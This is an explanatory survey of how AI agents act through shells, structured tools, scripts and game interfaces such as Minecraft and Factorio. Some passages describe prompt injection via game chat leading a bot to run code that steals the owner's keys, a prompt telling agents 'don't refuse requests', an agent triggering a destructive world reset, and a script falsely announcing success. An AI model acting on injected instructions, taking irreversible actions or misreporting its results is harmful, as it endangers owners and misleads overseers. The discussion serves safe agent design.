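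Xu and colleagues report the largest savings with Python, which took 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens than the shell alone. Their averages for individual models show smaller drops in steps, from 77 to 46 for Qwen, 65 to 47 for Kimi and 80 to 55 for Sonnet, so a reduction of about a third is a safer expectation. Token use fell mainly because the models did more in each step, so the harness re-sent the history fewer times. The total amount the models wrote and the output they received did not fall much. The models could also combine commands in the shell, but they did so less often.

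### Success on every attempt

The small structured tools had a different advantage, which an average success rate does not show. Someone who relies on an agent every day needs it to succeed nearly every time. Researchers measure this with *pass^k*, the probability that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent makes n attempts and c of them succeed, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure:

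pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If an agent solves a task 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, the true value of pass^5 is 0.7^5, or about 17%. An agent that attempts the task once each working day would therefore complete a five-day week without a failure only about one week in six.

An estimate from a few runs can be far from the true value. If 7 of 10 attempts succeed, the formula gives C(7, 5) / C(10, 5) = 21 / 252, or 8.3%. Other sets of ten will contain eight or nine successes and give higher figures, and the average over many sets is 17%. Researchers therefore average the measure over many tasks. The result also depends on how the failures are spread. Of two agents with an average success rate of 50%, one that always solves half its tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^5 of 50%, while one that solves each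 task half the time has a pass^5 of about 3%. The first agent is much easier to use safely, because its user can learn which tasks not to give it.

Adding the four small tools to the shell raised pass^5 for all three models, from 4.6% to 10.6% for Qwen, from 29.0% to 30.4% for Kimi and from 29.6% to 31.3% for Sonnet. Python alone lowered it for all three, though only slightly for Sonnet. The largest improvement Xu and colleagues report, 4.7-fold, is for nine successes in a row by the weakest model, whose rate rose from 2.0% to 9.4%.

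Qwen gained the most because it had made clumsy mistakes most often. With the shell alone, it averaged 1.64 edits that broke files and 0.96 malformed commands per run. The small tools cut these to 0.19 and 0.01. The two stronger models rarely made such mistakes. For them, the small tools mainly split up work they would have done in one shell command, and their input grew by about 20%.

*CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) took structured editing further by parsing a program into its functions, classes and methods and letting the model name the one to read, replace or remove. Ordinary editing tools treat a program as plain text, so a model has to reproduce a function's text exactly to delete it. In one example, an agent deleting a function with text tools read about 300 lines and rewrote 44 of them, while with CODESTRUCT it read about 50 lines and requested the deletion in two lines.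 The editing tool also rejects any change that would leave the file with a syntax error.

On 500 bug-fixing tasks, four of six models gained between 1.2 and 5.0 points, and Qwen3-8B stayed about the same. GPT-5-nano went from 19.6% to 40.4%, mainly because the number of tasks it finished without submitting any change fell from 233 to 36. Costs fell for every model except GPT-5-nano, which cost 41% more as it kept working on tasks it would previously have abandoned.

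Both studies suggest that structured tools help most when a model can identify the change to make but often fails to express it correctly. Structured tools also let the harness reject certain mistakes. A syntax check catches only syntax errors, so it would still accept an edit that deletes the wrong function.

### Whether a shell is enough

A shell can also run Python, so a builder might offer only a shell, which is often a good choice for quality and cost. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared these interfaces on office work and found that agents with only a shell had the best overall performance at the lowest cost. Scripts limited to an approved list of functions came next, using fewer tokens than direct calls with similar or slightly better results.

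Other tests give no fixed ranking. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) compared three setups for Claude Code and Codex: their usual tools, a shell with tools for reading files, and a single tool that runs Python and shell code. Success rates stayed within three points of each other. On calculation tasks, the single tool cost Claude Code 24.6% less than the cheapest alternative. On bug fixes in existing projects, it cost Claude Code 14.4% more, though that difference could be chance, and Codex 19.9% less. Claude Code's extra cost arose partly because it had to write a script for every edit it would normally have made with one call. Codex saved money partly by bundling several lookups into one script and printing less of what they returned.

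Both agents ran with their sandboxes and approval prompts switched off. That is sensible in an experiment about cost, but the results therefore exclude the time a person would spend reviewing the code, and they don't show which form is safer.

Comparisons between command-line programs and MCP tools vary even more. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), attaching MCP tools made Codex cost 16 times as much on one software task, while Claude Code became 43% cheaper and OpenCode's cost hardly changed. The paper describes this comparison as inconclusive. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) gave both interfaces the same abilities in a text-based simulation of household chores, and found that Qwen3-14B made 57.1 calls per task with MCP and 46.9 with the command line. A builder can't assume that either paper's results will hold in another harness.

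The difference in access is more predictable. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) notes that command-line tools give full capability by default, whereas an MCP connection offers only declared operations. For example, a shell with a company's database program installed can usually delete records as well as read them, but an MCP server for the same database can be limited to reading. This restriction helps only if the declared operations are narrow.

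Shell programs also pass plain text to one another, which makes some mistakes hard to notice. If one program starts printing a header line above its results, the next program may count the header as a record, and neither will report an error.

### When the model has to look at a result

A script can only handle cases that the model anticipated while writing it. It can select orders over $500, but it can't flag a customer's letter that sounds like a threat unless the model wrote a test for that. The builder therefore needs to know which intermediate results the model should read.

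Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose in *HyperTool* that steps belong in one script when the model needs only their combined result. For example, a script can look up the coordinates of two towns and calculate the distance between them, because the model doesn't need the coordinates themselves. A result should return to the model if it could change the plan, if its format is unknown, if it might show that the current approach is wrong, or if somebody has to judge what it means.

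Qwen3-32B's accuracy on a set of MCP tasks rose from 15.7% to 35.3% after training on examples that follow this rule. The gain reflects both the training and the interface. Without this training, the same model reached 25.5% with CodeAct.

Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, compared scripts with separate calls on tasks from ten MCP servers and found a similar boundary. Scripts used fewer turns, fewer tokens and less time, and other language models rated the results about equally good in most settings. Scripts did best on unit conversions, scientific calculations and jobs in which one result leads to many independent lookups. Separate calls were sometimes better for summarizing Wikipedia or Reddit, deciding which results were relevant, and tasks that needed repeated attempts. On some tasks involving three servers, scripts failed because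 the model had left a condition out of the program, whereas a model making separate calls could notice the problem and adjust.

Several short scripts often work better than one long one. In the persistent sessions that Mao and colleagues tested, a model can fetch data with one script and inspect a few rows before writing the next. Each inspection takes an extra turn, but the model doesn't have to guess the whole procedure in advance.

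### A procedure for choosing

The cost of a wrong action should come first, because it can rule out some of the forms before efficiency matters.

1. List the actions that nobody can undo, such as payments, emails and deletions without a backup. Make each of them a structured call with narrow arguments, and have the harness check it or hold it for approval. Keep these actions out of scripts, where one approval can cover many of them.
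2. Mark the points at which the model has to judge a result. End the script at each of these points and return the result to the model.
3. Count the calls between those points. One or two are simplest as structured calls. Anthropic suggests a script from about three calls that depend on one another. If the calls are independent, the model can send them together in one response, and a script becomes worthwhile for large batches. The break-even point of 26 calls in Patel and colleagues' test is a rough guide for short results.
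4. Look at how much data the calls return. If the answer needs only a total or a few rows out of thousands, use a script even for a single call. If the model should read everything, a script adds little.
5. Offer a shell if the job needs programs or files that no function covers, and only on a machine that the builder can isolate and restore.

OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* lets developers specify whether the model may call each tool directly, from a program, or either way. Anthropic has a similar setting and recommends scripts for operations that are safe to repeat. A script that fails halfway may run again from the beginning, which is harmless if it only checks a balance but could send a payment twice.

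The builder should then run the chosen model several times on realistic tasks, using the real tools or safe copies that return realistic data. GPT-5.4-mini's trouble with line breaks shows why the exact model matters. Repeated runs also give an estimate of pass^k.

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to refund customers whose late deliveries caused them real trouble. The shop has 300 recent orders. A script fetches them all, compares the promised and actual dates, and prints the 12 late ones with the customers' messages. The model reads the messages, because a date comparison can't show whether someone missed a birthday or didn't mind the delay. It decides to refund nine customers and makes a structured call to `refund` for each, with an order number and an amount. The harness rejects any amount above the order's price and any second refund for the same order, and a member of staff approves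 the rest.

The shop could instead give the agent a shell and the password to its payment system. The agent might finish in fewer turns, but it could also send refunds without calling the `refund` function, which would bypass the harness's checks on amounts and duplicates.

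## Playing Minecraft through a programming interface

Game agents can also act through narrow functions or free-form code. An agent that plays Minecraft through a programming interface usually sends short programs instead of reading the screen and pressing keys.

### From the model to the game

Minecraft's world consists of blocks one metre wide. Players dig up blocks, turn the materials into tools by following recipes, and fight monsters. Suppose an agent needs three pieces of cobblestone, which players get by digging up stone. Its action passes through four layers:

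1. The model writes a line of JavaScript, such as `await mineBlock(bot, "stone", 3)`.
2. `mineBlock` is a helper function that the agent's builders wrote. It looks for stone within 32 blocks of the character and picks up to three blocks.
3. The helper calls Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library that controls a character. Mineflayer and its plugins walk the character to each block, dig it up and collect what drops.
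4. The game server receives these moves over a network connection. It holds the world, applies the rules and reports what has changed.

The server enforces the same rules on the character as on any other player, so a character without a pickaxe gets no cobblestone, but the helper functions don't enforce any rules. For example, `mineBlock` comes from Voyager, an agent built around OpenAI's GPT-4 and described in *VOYAGER* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023). The researchers instructed the model to use `mineBlock` instead of Mineflayer's own digging function, and never to search farther than 32 blocks, but its programs could still call the digging function.

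### What the interface supplies

PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer* supports block search, movement, fighting, crafting, digging and chat. A widely used plugin, *mineflayer pathfinder*, adds route planning. Together they automate much of what a person would do by eye and hand.

| Job | A person at the screen | A program using Mineflayer |
|---|---|---|
| Find iron ore | Explores and digs until some is visible | Searches for the block by name, even behind solid rock |
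| Walk to a distant place | Steers around each obstacle | Gives a destination, and the plugin plans the route, digging or placing blocks where necessary |
| Check supplies | Opens the inventory and recognizes the icons | Reads a list of names and quantities |
| Craft a tool | Places the ingredients in a grid | Names the tool |
| Judge an enemy's condition | Watches how it moves and reacts | Reads its health and other internal values |

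Some of this information isn't available to human players. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four Google DeepMind agents finished the game by killing its final monster, the Ender Dragon. Between attempts, the agents read the number of the dragon's current behaviour phase from the game's internal data.

Exact numbers also let a program calculate. To reach the dragon, players have to find an underground stronghold. They can throw an item called an Eye of Ender, which flies toward the nearest one. One of the four agents threw two eyes from different places and recorded their positions every 50 milliseconds. On a flat map with coordinates x and z, the path of one eye was approximately:

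(x, z) = (17.5, −164.5) + t × (0.3237, −0.9461)

Here t is the distance from the throw. The program made a similar line for the other eye and calculated that the two lines crossed at (432, −1376), about 1,280 metres from that throw. The portal room was at (463, −1406), so the estimate was 43 metres off. A person can use the same method but has to judge the angles from the screen.

### Voyager's cycle

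Voyager repeats a cycle that begins with choosing a task and usually ends with saving a program:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task. Its prompt contains the character's condition, the tasks completed and failed so far, and the general aim of discovering as many different things as possible. Wang and colleagues told it to avoid building tasks because the text it received couldn't confirm whether a building had the right shape.
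2. The harness retrieves five stored skills. A *skill* is a program that completed an earlier task. Each has a short description, which software converts into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. In 309 test searches, the right skill was among the first five 96.5% of the time.
3. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function. It first explains why any earlier attempt failed and makes a plan.
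4. The harness runs the function in the game.
5. The harness collects the program's chat messages, any error and the character's new condition.
6. A second copy of GPT-4, called the critic, reads the task and the character's condition. It decides whether the task succeeded and, if not, suggests a correction. Steps 2 to 6 then repeat with this feedback in the prompt.
7. If the critic accepts the result, GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, describes the function, and the harness adds it to the skill library.
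8. After four failed rounds of code, the harness records the failure and asks for another task. It may propose the failed one again later.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the feedback with a program for making a stone shovel, which requires one piece of cobblestone and two sticks. Two wooden planks make four sticks. The character had neither planks nor sticks, so the helper functions reported in the chat that it needed two more planks to make sticks and two more sticks to make the shovel.

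GPT-4 then added the missing steps. In simplified form, the new part of the program was:

```javascript
if (sticks < 2) {
  if (planks < 2) {
    await mineBlock(bot, "acacia_log", 1);
    await craftItem(bot, "acacia_planks", 1);
  }
  await craftItem(bot, "stick", 1);
}
await craftItem(bot, "stone_shovel", 1);
```

The `1` in `craftItem` means that the character follows the recipe once, however many items that makes. If the character starts with one piece of cobblestone and stands near a crafting table, its supplies change as follows:

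| After this step | Logs | Planks | Sticks | Cobblestone | Shovels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mine a log | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Craft planks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Craft sticks | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Craft the shovel | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The correction was easy because the message listed the missing item and the quantity. Wang and colleagues wrote such messages into the helper functions. If the message had been only "crafting failed", GPT-4 would have had to guess what was wrong.

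The critic can easily confirm that the character has a shovel, because it appears in the inventory, but events are harder to confirm. One example in the critic's prompt counts a character holding rotten flesh as having killed a zombie, although a player can also find rotten flesh in a chest. The critic also sometimes missed real successes, failing to recognize string as evidence that the character had beaten a spider.

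### Voyager's results

Voyager obtained 63 distinct items in 160 rounds of prompting. That was 3.3 times as many as the other methods tested, according to the preprint, or 3.1 times as many, according to the journal version of *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). The other methods, such as ReAct, were designed for text tasks, so Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to Minecraft. They ran each method three times.

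The researchers also tested Voyager without its skill library to measure how much the library helped. The table gives the average number of rounds needed to reach each level of tools.

| Tools | With skill library | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 6 | 7 |
| Stone | 11 | 9 |
| Iron | 21 | 29 |
| Diamond | 102, in one of three trials | Not reached in three trials |

These results are only weak evidence that the library helps. The number of rounds needed to reach iron tools varied by about 7 with the library and 11 without it, so the two ranges overlap. Only one of the six runs reached diamond tools. It was one of the three that used the library, but there would be an even chance of that if the library made no difference.

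A test in new worlds gives better evidence. The character started with an empty inventory and had to obtain one of four items, such as a compass or a diamond pickaxe. With the library from its earlier play, Voyager succeeded in all 12 runs and averaged 18 to 21 rounds per item. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 of 12 runs and averaged 26 to 36 rounds. When Wang and colleagues removed the critic, the number of items discovered fell by 73%.

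The game was also easier than usual, because a character that died kept its possessions. Wang and colleagues didn't compare Voyager with agents that play from pixels, because Mineflayer handles problems that those agents must solve themselves. An agent that sees only the screen has to recognize a tree, walk up to it, aim and hold down a mouse button, while Voyager calls `mineBlock`. Any comparison between the two kinds of agent therefore measures their interfaces as much as their models.

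### Teams and buildings

*Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025) describes Mindcraft, open-source software that connects models to Minecraft characters. Mindcraft has 47 ready-made commands. For example, `!givePlayer("randy", "oak_log", 4)` makes a character find Randy, walk over and drop four logs. A model can also write its own JavaScript when no command fits.

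MineCollab, built on Mindcraft, is a set of cooking, crafting and construction tasks for two to five agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, succeeding in 64% of cooking tasks and 47% of crafting tasks, and averaging 36% on a score for how closely a building matched its plan. Success fell from as much as 90% with two agents to less than 30% with five. Agents duplicated one another's work, competed for the same furnace, and sometimes tore down what a teammate had just built.

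White and colleagues identify communication as the main obstacle to collaboration. The Mindcraft harness may have contributed to the problem, because it allowed only two agents in a conversation at once. In Google DeepMind's later experiment, every chat message reached all four agents. MineCollab measures collaboration, so it doesn't show whether the 47 commands work better than free code.

Lee, Sidhu and colleagues (2026), in *MineCEraft*, used Mindcraft for 723 building tasks, such as "Build a stone arch bridge." Fixed rules checked the finished structures, for instance by tracing whether every block connected to the ground. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro usually chose the right materials but scored only 50% to 56% for shape, while people scored 99% on a smaller sample of the tasks. On a simulation of the stresses in each structure, the models scored 43% to 57% and people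 94%. So knowing the exact coordinates of every block didn't give these models a good sense of how to design an arch or support a roof, though newer models may do better.

### A factory that keeps running

Factorio is a game about building automated factories, in which one misplaced machine can stop a production line. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) connects models to the game through a persistent Python session with 10 functions for observing and 13 for acting. An agent can place a drill on iron ore, put a chest beside it, and test whether the drill is working, all in the same program.

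The session's variables can go out of date even if no program changes them. A variable that describes a furnace records the furnace's condition when the agent queried it, but the factory keeps running. The agent has to query the furnace again before relying on that information.

In the harder of the 24 set tasks, models placed machines too close together or left no room for connections. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded in 21.9% of attempts. When a factory produced too little, agents often checked whether each machine worked but not whether the machines fit together sensibly. GPT-4o once misused the same function for 78 steps in a row and got the same error each time.

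Agents have made considerable progress since then. *Prime Agent* (2026) reports a seven-day run in the same environment with Claude Sonnet 5, which completed 24 of the game's 196 technologies and was still advancing at the end. During the run, a destructive reset of the world cut the number of completed technologies from five to one. The agent recovered, but the paper concludes that the model handled irreversible actions poorly.

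In earlier work, Hopkins and colleagues saw no direct cheating by the agents, but found that the agents could occasionally trigger a reset of the game. A saved world makes mistakes reversible only if the agent can't erase or reload it, so the people running the experiment should keep control of the reset function and the saved copies.

### Four agents finish Minecraft

The four agents in Google DeepMind's October 2026 experiment, all running Gemini 4 Argon, had far less help than Voyager. They received the standard Mineflayer library and its documentation, the pathfinding plugin and a one-paragraph goal. They had no ready-made helper functions or system for proposing tasks. Their general instructions were to check results, build reusable tools and keep shared notes.

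The agents defeated the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes and wrote 2,783 programs along the way. About 22% of the programs ended in an error, and the characters died 605 times. The final part of the game took nearly 14 hours. About 21 hours into the attempt, one agent realized that crystals on tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health. It also found that the characters could reach the crystals by climbing stacks of dirt. The winning attempt cost about $520 at the provider's introductory list price.

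Wang and colleagues had built the task proposer, critic and skill library themselves, but general coding agents could now write their own tools and decide what to do next. Faldor and colleagues report only one run, played on Easy difficulty, and one run can't show how often such a team would succeed. Gemini had also been trained on a great deal of information about Minecraft, so success in an unfamiliar game would be stronger evidence of general ability.

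When a program reached its time limit, some of its code could keep controlling the character after the next program started, so the character could receive conflicting commands. The agents wrote a counter that made leftover code stop itself, and 1,519 of their programs referred to it.

### When game code reaches the computer

A game interface that accepts free-form code is also a code interpreter. When a model plays Minecraft by writing JavaScript, that code runs on a real computer. Node.js, the usual software for running JavaScript outside a web browser, lets code read files, start other programs and open network connections unless something prevents it. In 2023, Wang and colleagues called Minecraft "a safe and harmless 3D video game environment", which is a fair description of the game but does not cover what the code can do to the computer.

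On a public server, strangers may be able to influence that code. For example, a player could write in the chat that the bot has a fault and must run a certain program to fix it. If this prompt injection works, the resulting code runs on the bot owner's computer, where it might read passwords or the API keys for the model, even though the player only has access to the game.

Mindcraft's documentation warns owners not to connect a bot to public servers while code writing is on. Code writing is off by default, and owners can turn it on with the `allow_insecure_coding` setting. The code runs in a sandbox, but the documentation says this is still vulnerable to injection attacks and recommends additional protection such as Docker containers, which separate a program from the rest of the computer.

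Prompts can add to the risk. The prompt that White and colleagues published for their experiments instructs the model to use commands immediately when somebody asks, and includes the words "don't refuse requests". That is sensible when every speaker is a cooperating agent in a closed experiment, but would be dangerous on a server open to strangers.

In Google DeepMind's setup, programs sent to the characters could not start processes or write files. The agents' shells and file-editing tools were on separate cloud machines, so these limits did not apply to them. Faldor and colleagues found that none of the game programs made a network request, but this does not show that the restrictions would have blocked one.

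An agent can harm other players even if the host computer is protected. Its character can empty their chests, attack them or dig through their houses without breaking any rule of the game. Some accounts also have operator rights, which allow them to change the rules or remove players. Minecraft treats a chat line that begins with a slash as a command, so an agent with one of these accounts and an unrestricted chat function can administer the server. Google DeepMind disabled cheat commands for its run.

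### Free code or a fixed list of commands

With a fixed command list, as with structured tool calls, the harness can check each command before it runs. A reviewer can also read all 47 of Mindcraft's commands before the game starts. Google DeepMind's team, by contrast, produced a new program about every 35 seconds, too fast for anyone to review each one properly.

One broad command can undo the protection of a narrow list, as can a structured call that accepts any shell command. Mindcraft's `!newAction` is a broad command that takes a description in ordinary English, such as a request to build a wall, and has the model write JavaScript for it. Some projects don't filter commands at all. *Minecraft MCP Bot*, which connects models to Minecraft, runs any Mineflayer command without validation, including destructive ones, as its developers warn.

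With free code, an agent could write a command that few people would think to include, such as one that measures the flight of two eyes of ender and finds where the lines cross. But a fixed list of commands can be enough even for a long game. Faldor and colleagues cite a community project from September 2026 in which one Claude Opus 5 agent defeated the dragon with 37 high-level tools. It played on Normal difficulty, which is harder than the setting in their own experiment. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which interface is better.

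For a public server, a fixed list of commands that doesn't include writing code is the better choice. An agent that needs to write arbitrary code should play on a private server, from a computer that holds nothing of value.

### Skills that nobody reviews again

Voyager adds a program to its library as soon as the critic accepts the result, without requiring human approval. GPT-4 can then call that program from new ones. The critic checks only whether the task succeeded, so it would probably accept a program that made a shovel but dug through a neighbour's wall to get the stone.

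One of the skills that Wang and colleagues published, `craftWoodenPlanks`, contains a bug. It looks for a log in the inventory and mines one if it finds none. It then still uses the empty result of the first search, and stops with an error because it can't determine which planks to make. The skill works whenever the character already has a log, which is probably how it passed the check. Another published skill reports that it has mined ten blocks without counting them, although its helper function mines fewer if fewer are nearby.

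The same kind of error occurred in the 2026 experiment, when one agent's program announced a success that hadn't happened. Two minutes later, the agent told its teammates that the message had come from "an unguarded script branch". The agent noticed this error, but an old skill can repeat a false announcement every time another program calls it.

Wang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to describe only the main function of each program in the library and leave out any helper functions defined with it. A description could therefore be accurate about the main task but omit something harmful in a helper, so reading the descriptions isn't a substitute for reading the code. If a stranger's chat message influenced the code, that influence would remain in the saved program after the message had left the prompt.

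Reusing code spreads corrections as well as faults. In the first 20 minutes of Google DeepMind's run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting function. All four agents later wrote programs that included a helper function with the correction, 655 in total.

Developers can treat a new skill like any other change to shared software. They should keep earlier versions, record which run produced each one, and test the skill from several starting conditions, including an empty inventory. When a skill changes, they should also retest the programs that call it.

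A skill also needs to be reviewed again when the agent moves to a different world, even if its code stays the same. `mineBlock` chooses blocks by name and doesn't distinguish a log in a tree from a log in a cabin wall. A skill that gathers wood safely in an empty forest may damage other players' houses on a shared server.

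## Playing with named moves or keyboard and mouse

Most commercial games have no equivalent of Mineflayer, so an agent has to play them from images of the screen, using the key presses and mouse movements a person would make. The model can write those inputs itself, or it can choose from a list of named moves that fixed software translates into them.

### From a screenshot to a key press

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GameWorld*, built a harness that supports both methods in browser games. Suppose a character is standing in front of a gap and has to jump:

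1. The harness takes a screenshot and pauses the game while the model computes.
2. It sends the model the screenshot with the game's rules, the available controls, the task and the required output format.
3. The model writes one structured tool call. With keyboard and mouse, this might be `press_key("ArrowUp")`. With named moves, it might be `action_jump()`.
4. The harness looks up a named move in a table written for that game and finds the matching key. With either method, it then checks that the game's settings allow that key. An unknown move or a forbidden key has no effect.
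5. The game resumes, and browser-control software holds the key down for a set time, usually 200 to 500 milliseconds, before releasing it.
6. The harness reads the new state of the game, takes another screenshot and repeats the cycle.

Both methods produce the same key press, but a model using named moves only has to decide to jump, while a model using keyboard and mouse also has to use the right key. For a click, it has to work out the exact position on the screen.

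### The Minecraft controls

Sano and Itoga (2026), in *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)*, describe a typical set of controls for playing Minecraft from the screen. It has 20 keys and buttons:

| Purpose | Controls | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | Forward, back, left, right | 4 |
| Changing how the character moves | Jump, sprint, sneak | 3 |
| Acting on the world | Attack, use or place, drop | 3 |
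| Inventory | Open or close | 1 |
| Choosing an item to hold | Slots 1 to 9 | 9 |

The mouse turns the character's view, or moves a pointer when a menu is open. The model chooses one of 21 steps horizontally and one of 21 vertically, which gives 441 possible movements. The steps are finer near zero because the agent needs small movements to point at a menu item and large ones to turn around quickly.

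Some keys exclude each other, such as forward and back. That leaves 4,321 combinations of keys and buttons, or about 1.9 million possible actions once the 441 mouse movements are included. The agent chooses one of them 20 times a second, so one minute of play takes:

20 × 60 = 1,200 actions

If the model ran once for each action, it would have only 50 milliseconds per run. Sano and Itoga's model writes four actions at a time, so it runs 1,200 / 4 = 300 times a minute and has 200 milliseconds per run. But the agent can't react to anything new until it has finished all four actions.

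Breaking one log by hand takes about three seconds, or 60 actions with the attack button held down. With Voyager's `mineBlock`, one line of code found the log, walked to it and broke it. Because low-level control takes so many more actions, it favours small, fast models, and Sano and Itoga used one with about 3 billion parameters.

### Lumine's short commands

Many agents that use a computer for office work move the pointer straight to a position and click. *Lumine* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) explains why this fails in many games. In a 3D game the mouse usually turns the camera, so the distance and direction of the movement matter, and there may be no pointer to place. Tapping a key can also have a different effect from holding it.

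Lumine is an agent that plays the role-playing game *Genshin Impact*. It receives five screenshots a second and answers each with a short line of text. An invented example in its format is:

`-60 0 0; W; W; W Space; W Space; W; W`

The first three numbers turn the view 60 units to the left, with no vertical movement or scrolling. The next six groups each cover 33 milliseconds. A key stays down across consecutive groups that include it, so the character walks forward for the full 200 milliseconds, and the jump key is down for about 67. One minute of play takes 300 model runs, and the keys can change 1,800 times in that minute.

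The format is compact because each key is a single token and each entry's position shows its meaning. Lumine also saves time during routine movement by writing out its reasoning only when it needs a new plan.

ByteDance trained Lumine on 1,731 hours of human play, then on smaller sets of instructions and written reasoning. Lumine completed a five-hour storyline in *Genshin Impact* about as efficiently as human players. Without further training, it also finished the opening chapter of *Honkai: Star Rail*, which takes about five hours, and a mission of an hour and 40 minutes in *Wuthering Waves*. Both games resemble *Genshin Impact* in many ways, and *Honkai: Star Rail* comes from the same company, so these results are better evidence of transfer to similar games than to games in general.

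### Game-TARS and the meaning of a key

The agent in *Game-TARS* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) has three basic inputs: move the mouse by a given distance, click a mouse button, and press one or more keys. These work in any program with a graphical interface, so ByteDance could combine more than 20,000 hours of play from about 500 games.

The model was trained on many games in which Space means jump, so it sometimes pressed Space even when the prompt assigned jumping to the up arrow. To correct this, the researchers randomly replaced keys in the training data and changed the instructions to match, so that the model had to read the prompt to know, for example, that X meant "move forward". They also randomly rescaled the mouse movements, because the same movement turns the view by different amounts in different games.

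The model also tended to repeat its previous action. More than 90% of the actions in the recordings were the same as the one before, so a model could predict most of them without learning when to change. The researchers reduced the weight of repeated actions in training, counting the first in a run fully, the next half as much, the one after that a quarter, and so on. Accuracy on actions that differed from the previous one rose from 12% to 39%, and success in Minecraft combat rose from 14.5% to 22.2%, even though overall accuracy at predicting human actions fell from 59% to 47%.

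Agents need a lot of training data to play well with keyboard and mouse. In Minecraft, agents trained on less than 10 billion tokens did worse with these inputs than with commands that point at things on the screen. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised the keyboard-and-mouse success rate from 42% to 65%, and adding images, text and other agents' work raised it to 72%. Named moves or game-specific functions would have made data from different games harder to combine, because each game has its own.

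Written reasoning helped in some games and hurt in others. In the number puzzle *2048*, reasoning before every move raised the average score from 445 to 986. In the shooting game *Doom*, it lowered the score from 13.2 to 7.2, partly because the model sometimes wrongly concluded that it had already reached its goal.

### Learning when to switch

A fixed level of action may suit one part of a task but not the next. *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Minecraft agent trained to choose a level at every step. It can use raw keyboard and mouse input, general movements such as walking forward, or a command aimed at an object's position on the screen. When hunting a sheep, it mostly uses general movements to search, aimed commands to follow the animal, and raw input to strike quickly.

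The model first learned to write all three kinds of action from recorded play. It then practised single steps and received a reward whenever its action, translated into raw inputs, matched the recorded one, regardless of which kind of action it used. Finally, it practised 30 complete tasks. It scored 1 for each success and 0 for each failure, minus a small penalty for every token it wrote, so it learned to use short commands when they worked.

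He and colleagues also trained agents limited to one level and tested all of them on tasks outside the 30. The figures are average success rates.

| Level of action | Mining | Fighting | Crafting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw keys and mouse | 28.9% | 28.4% | 69.8% | 42.4% |
| Aimed commands | 27.2% | 33.9% | 57.2% | 39.4% |
| General movements | 41.5% | 26.8% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Chosen at each step | 40.0% | 28.4% | 78.8% | 49.1% |

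Switching had the best average, mostly because of its crafting results. General movements were slightly better for mining and aimed commands were better for fighting, so an agent built for only one kind of task may not need switching. On the 30 training tasks, raw inputs did slightly better overall, with 70.1% against 68.8%.

He et al. call their switching agent the best so far, with 54.6% over the whole benchmark against 42.2% for a version of Game-TARS trained only on games. The version of Game-TARS trained on a wider mix of data scored 72.0% on exploration and gathering, 66.1% on combat and 55.4% on crafting and other menu tasks. The switching agent clearly beats that version only in crafting.

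### SIMA 2

Google DeepMind's SIMA agents use one interface for many 3D games. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the first SIMA learned more than 600 short skills, such as climbing a ladder. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes its successor, which can also hold a conversation and plan several steps.

SIMA 2 receives video frames but no internal game data. It writes structured text, which software converts into presses of 96 keyboard keys, mouse clicks and relative mouse movements. It can write reasoning or a message to the user in the same output. In *No Man's Sky*, for example, a user asked what some egg-shaped objects were made of. The agent walked to one, read the text on the screen and answered that they seemed to be plants containing carbon.

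The agent is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, trained further on human play and on tasks that software could check. The SIMA Team measured its success in three ways. In research environments, a program read the game's own data. Commercial games rarely expose this data, so a program checked for particular text or colours on the screen, or for certain key presses. For many tasks, the text had to stay visible for several seconds so that opening the right menu by accident didn't count. Where neither method worked, five people watched a video of each attempt and judged whether it succeeded.

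SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA in the games used for training and came close to human players. The comparison with people somewhat favors the agent, because some tasks had a three-second limit and people often ran out of time. In Minecraft, which it was not trained on, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for the first SIMA.

Without the extra training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. The SIMA Team concludes that models don't learn to act in such worlds from text and images alone. This was true of the models available in 2025 when they had to produce raw inputs for 3D games. In *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, a games researcher at NYU, calls playing in real time from images alone "hard mode".

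The extra training also left SIMA 2 with lower scores than the original model, by 8.4% on programming, 15.4% on mathematics and 19.5% on science questions. The paper calls this a minor regression, but a drop of almost a fifth in science would matter in an agent that also has to give advice. The team's alternative is to have Gemini Pro monitor the game and periodically send instructions to SIMA 2, which can keep playing quickly while Gemini Pro takes longer to plan.

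### Both interfaces in 34 games

GameWorld gives the most direct comparison of named moves with keyboard and mouse. In April 2026, Ouyang and colleagues tested 13 models on 170 tasks in 34 browser games, including *Pac-Man*, *Tetris*, *Wordle* and a Minecraft clone. Five models used both interfaces and eight used only one, for a total of 18 model-interface pairs.

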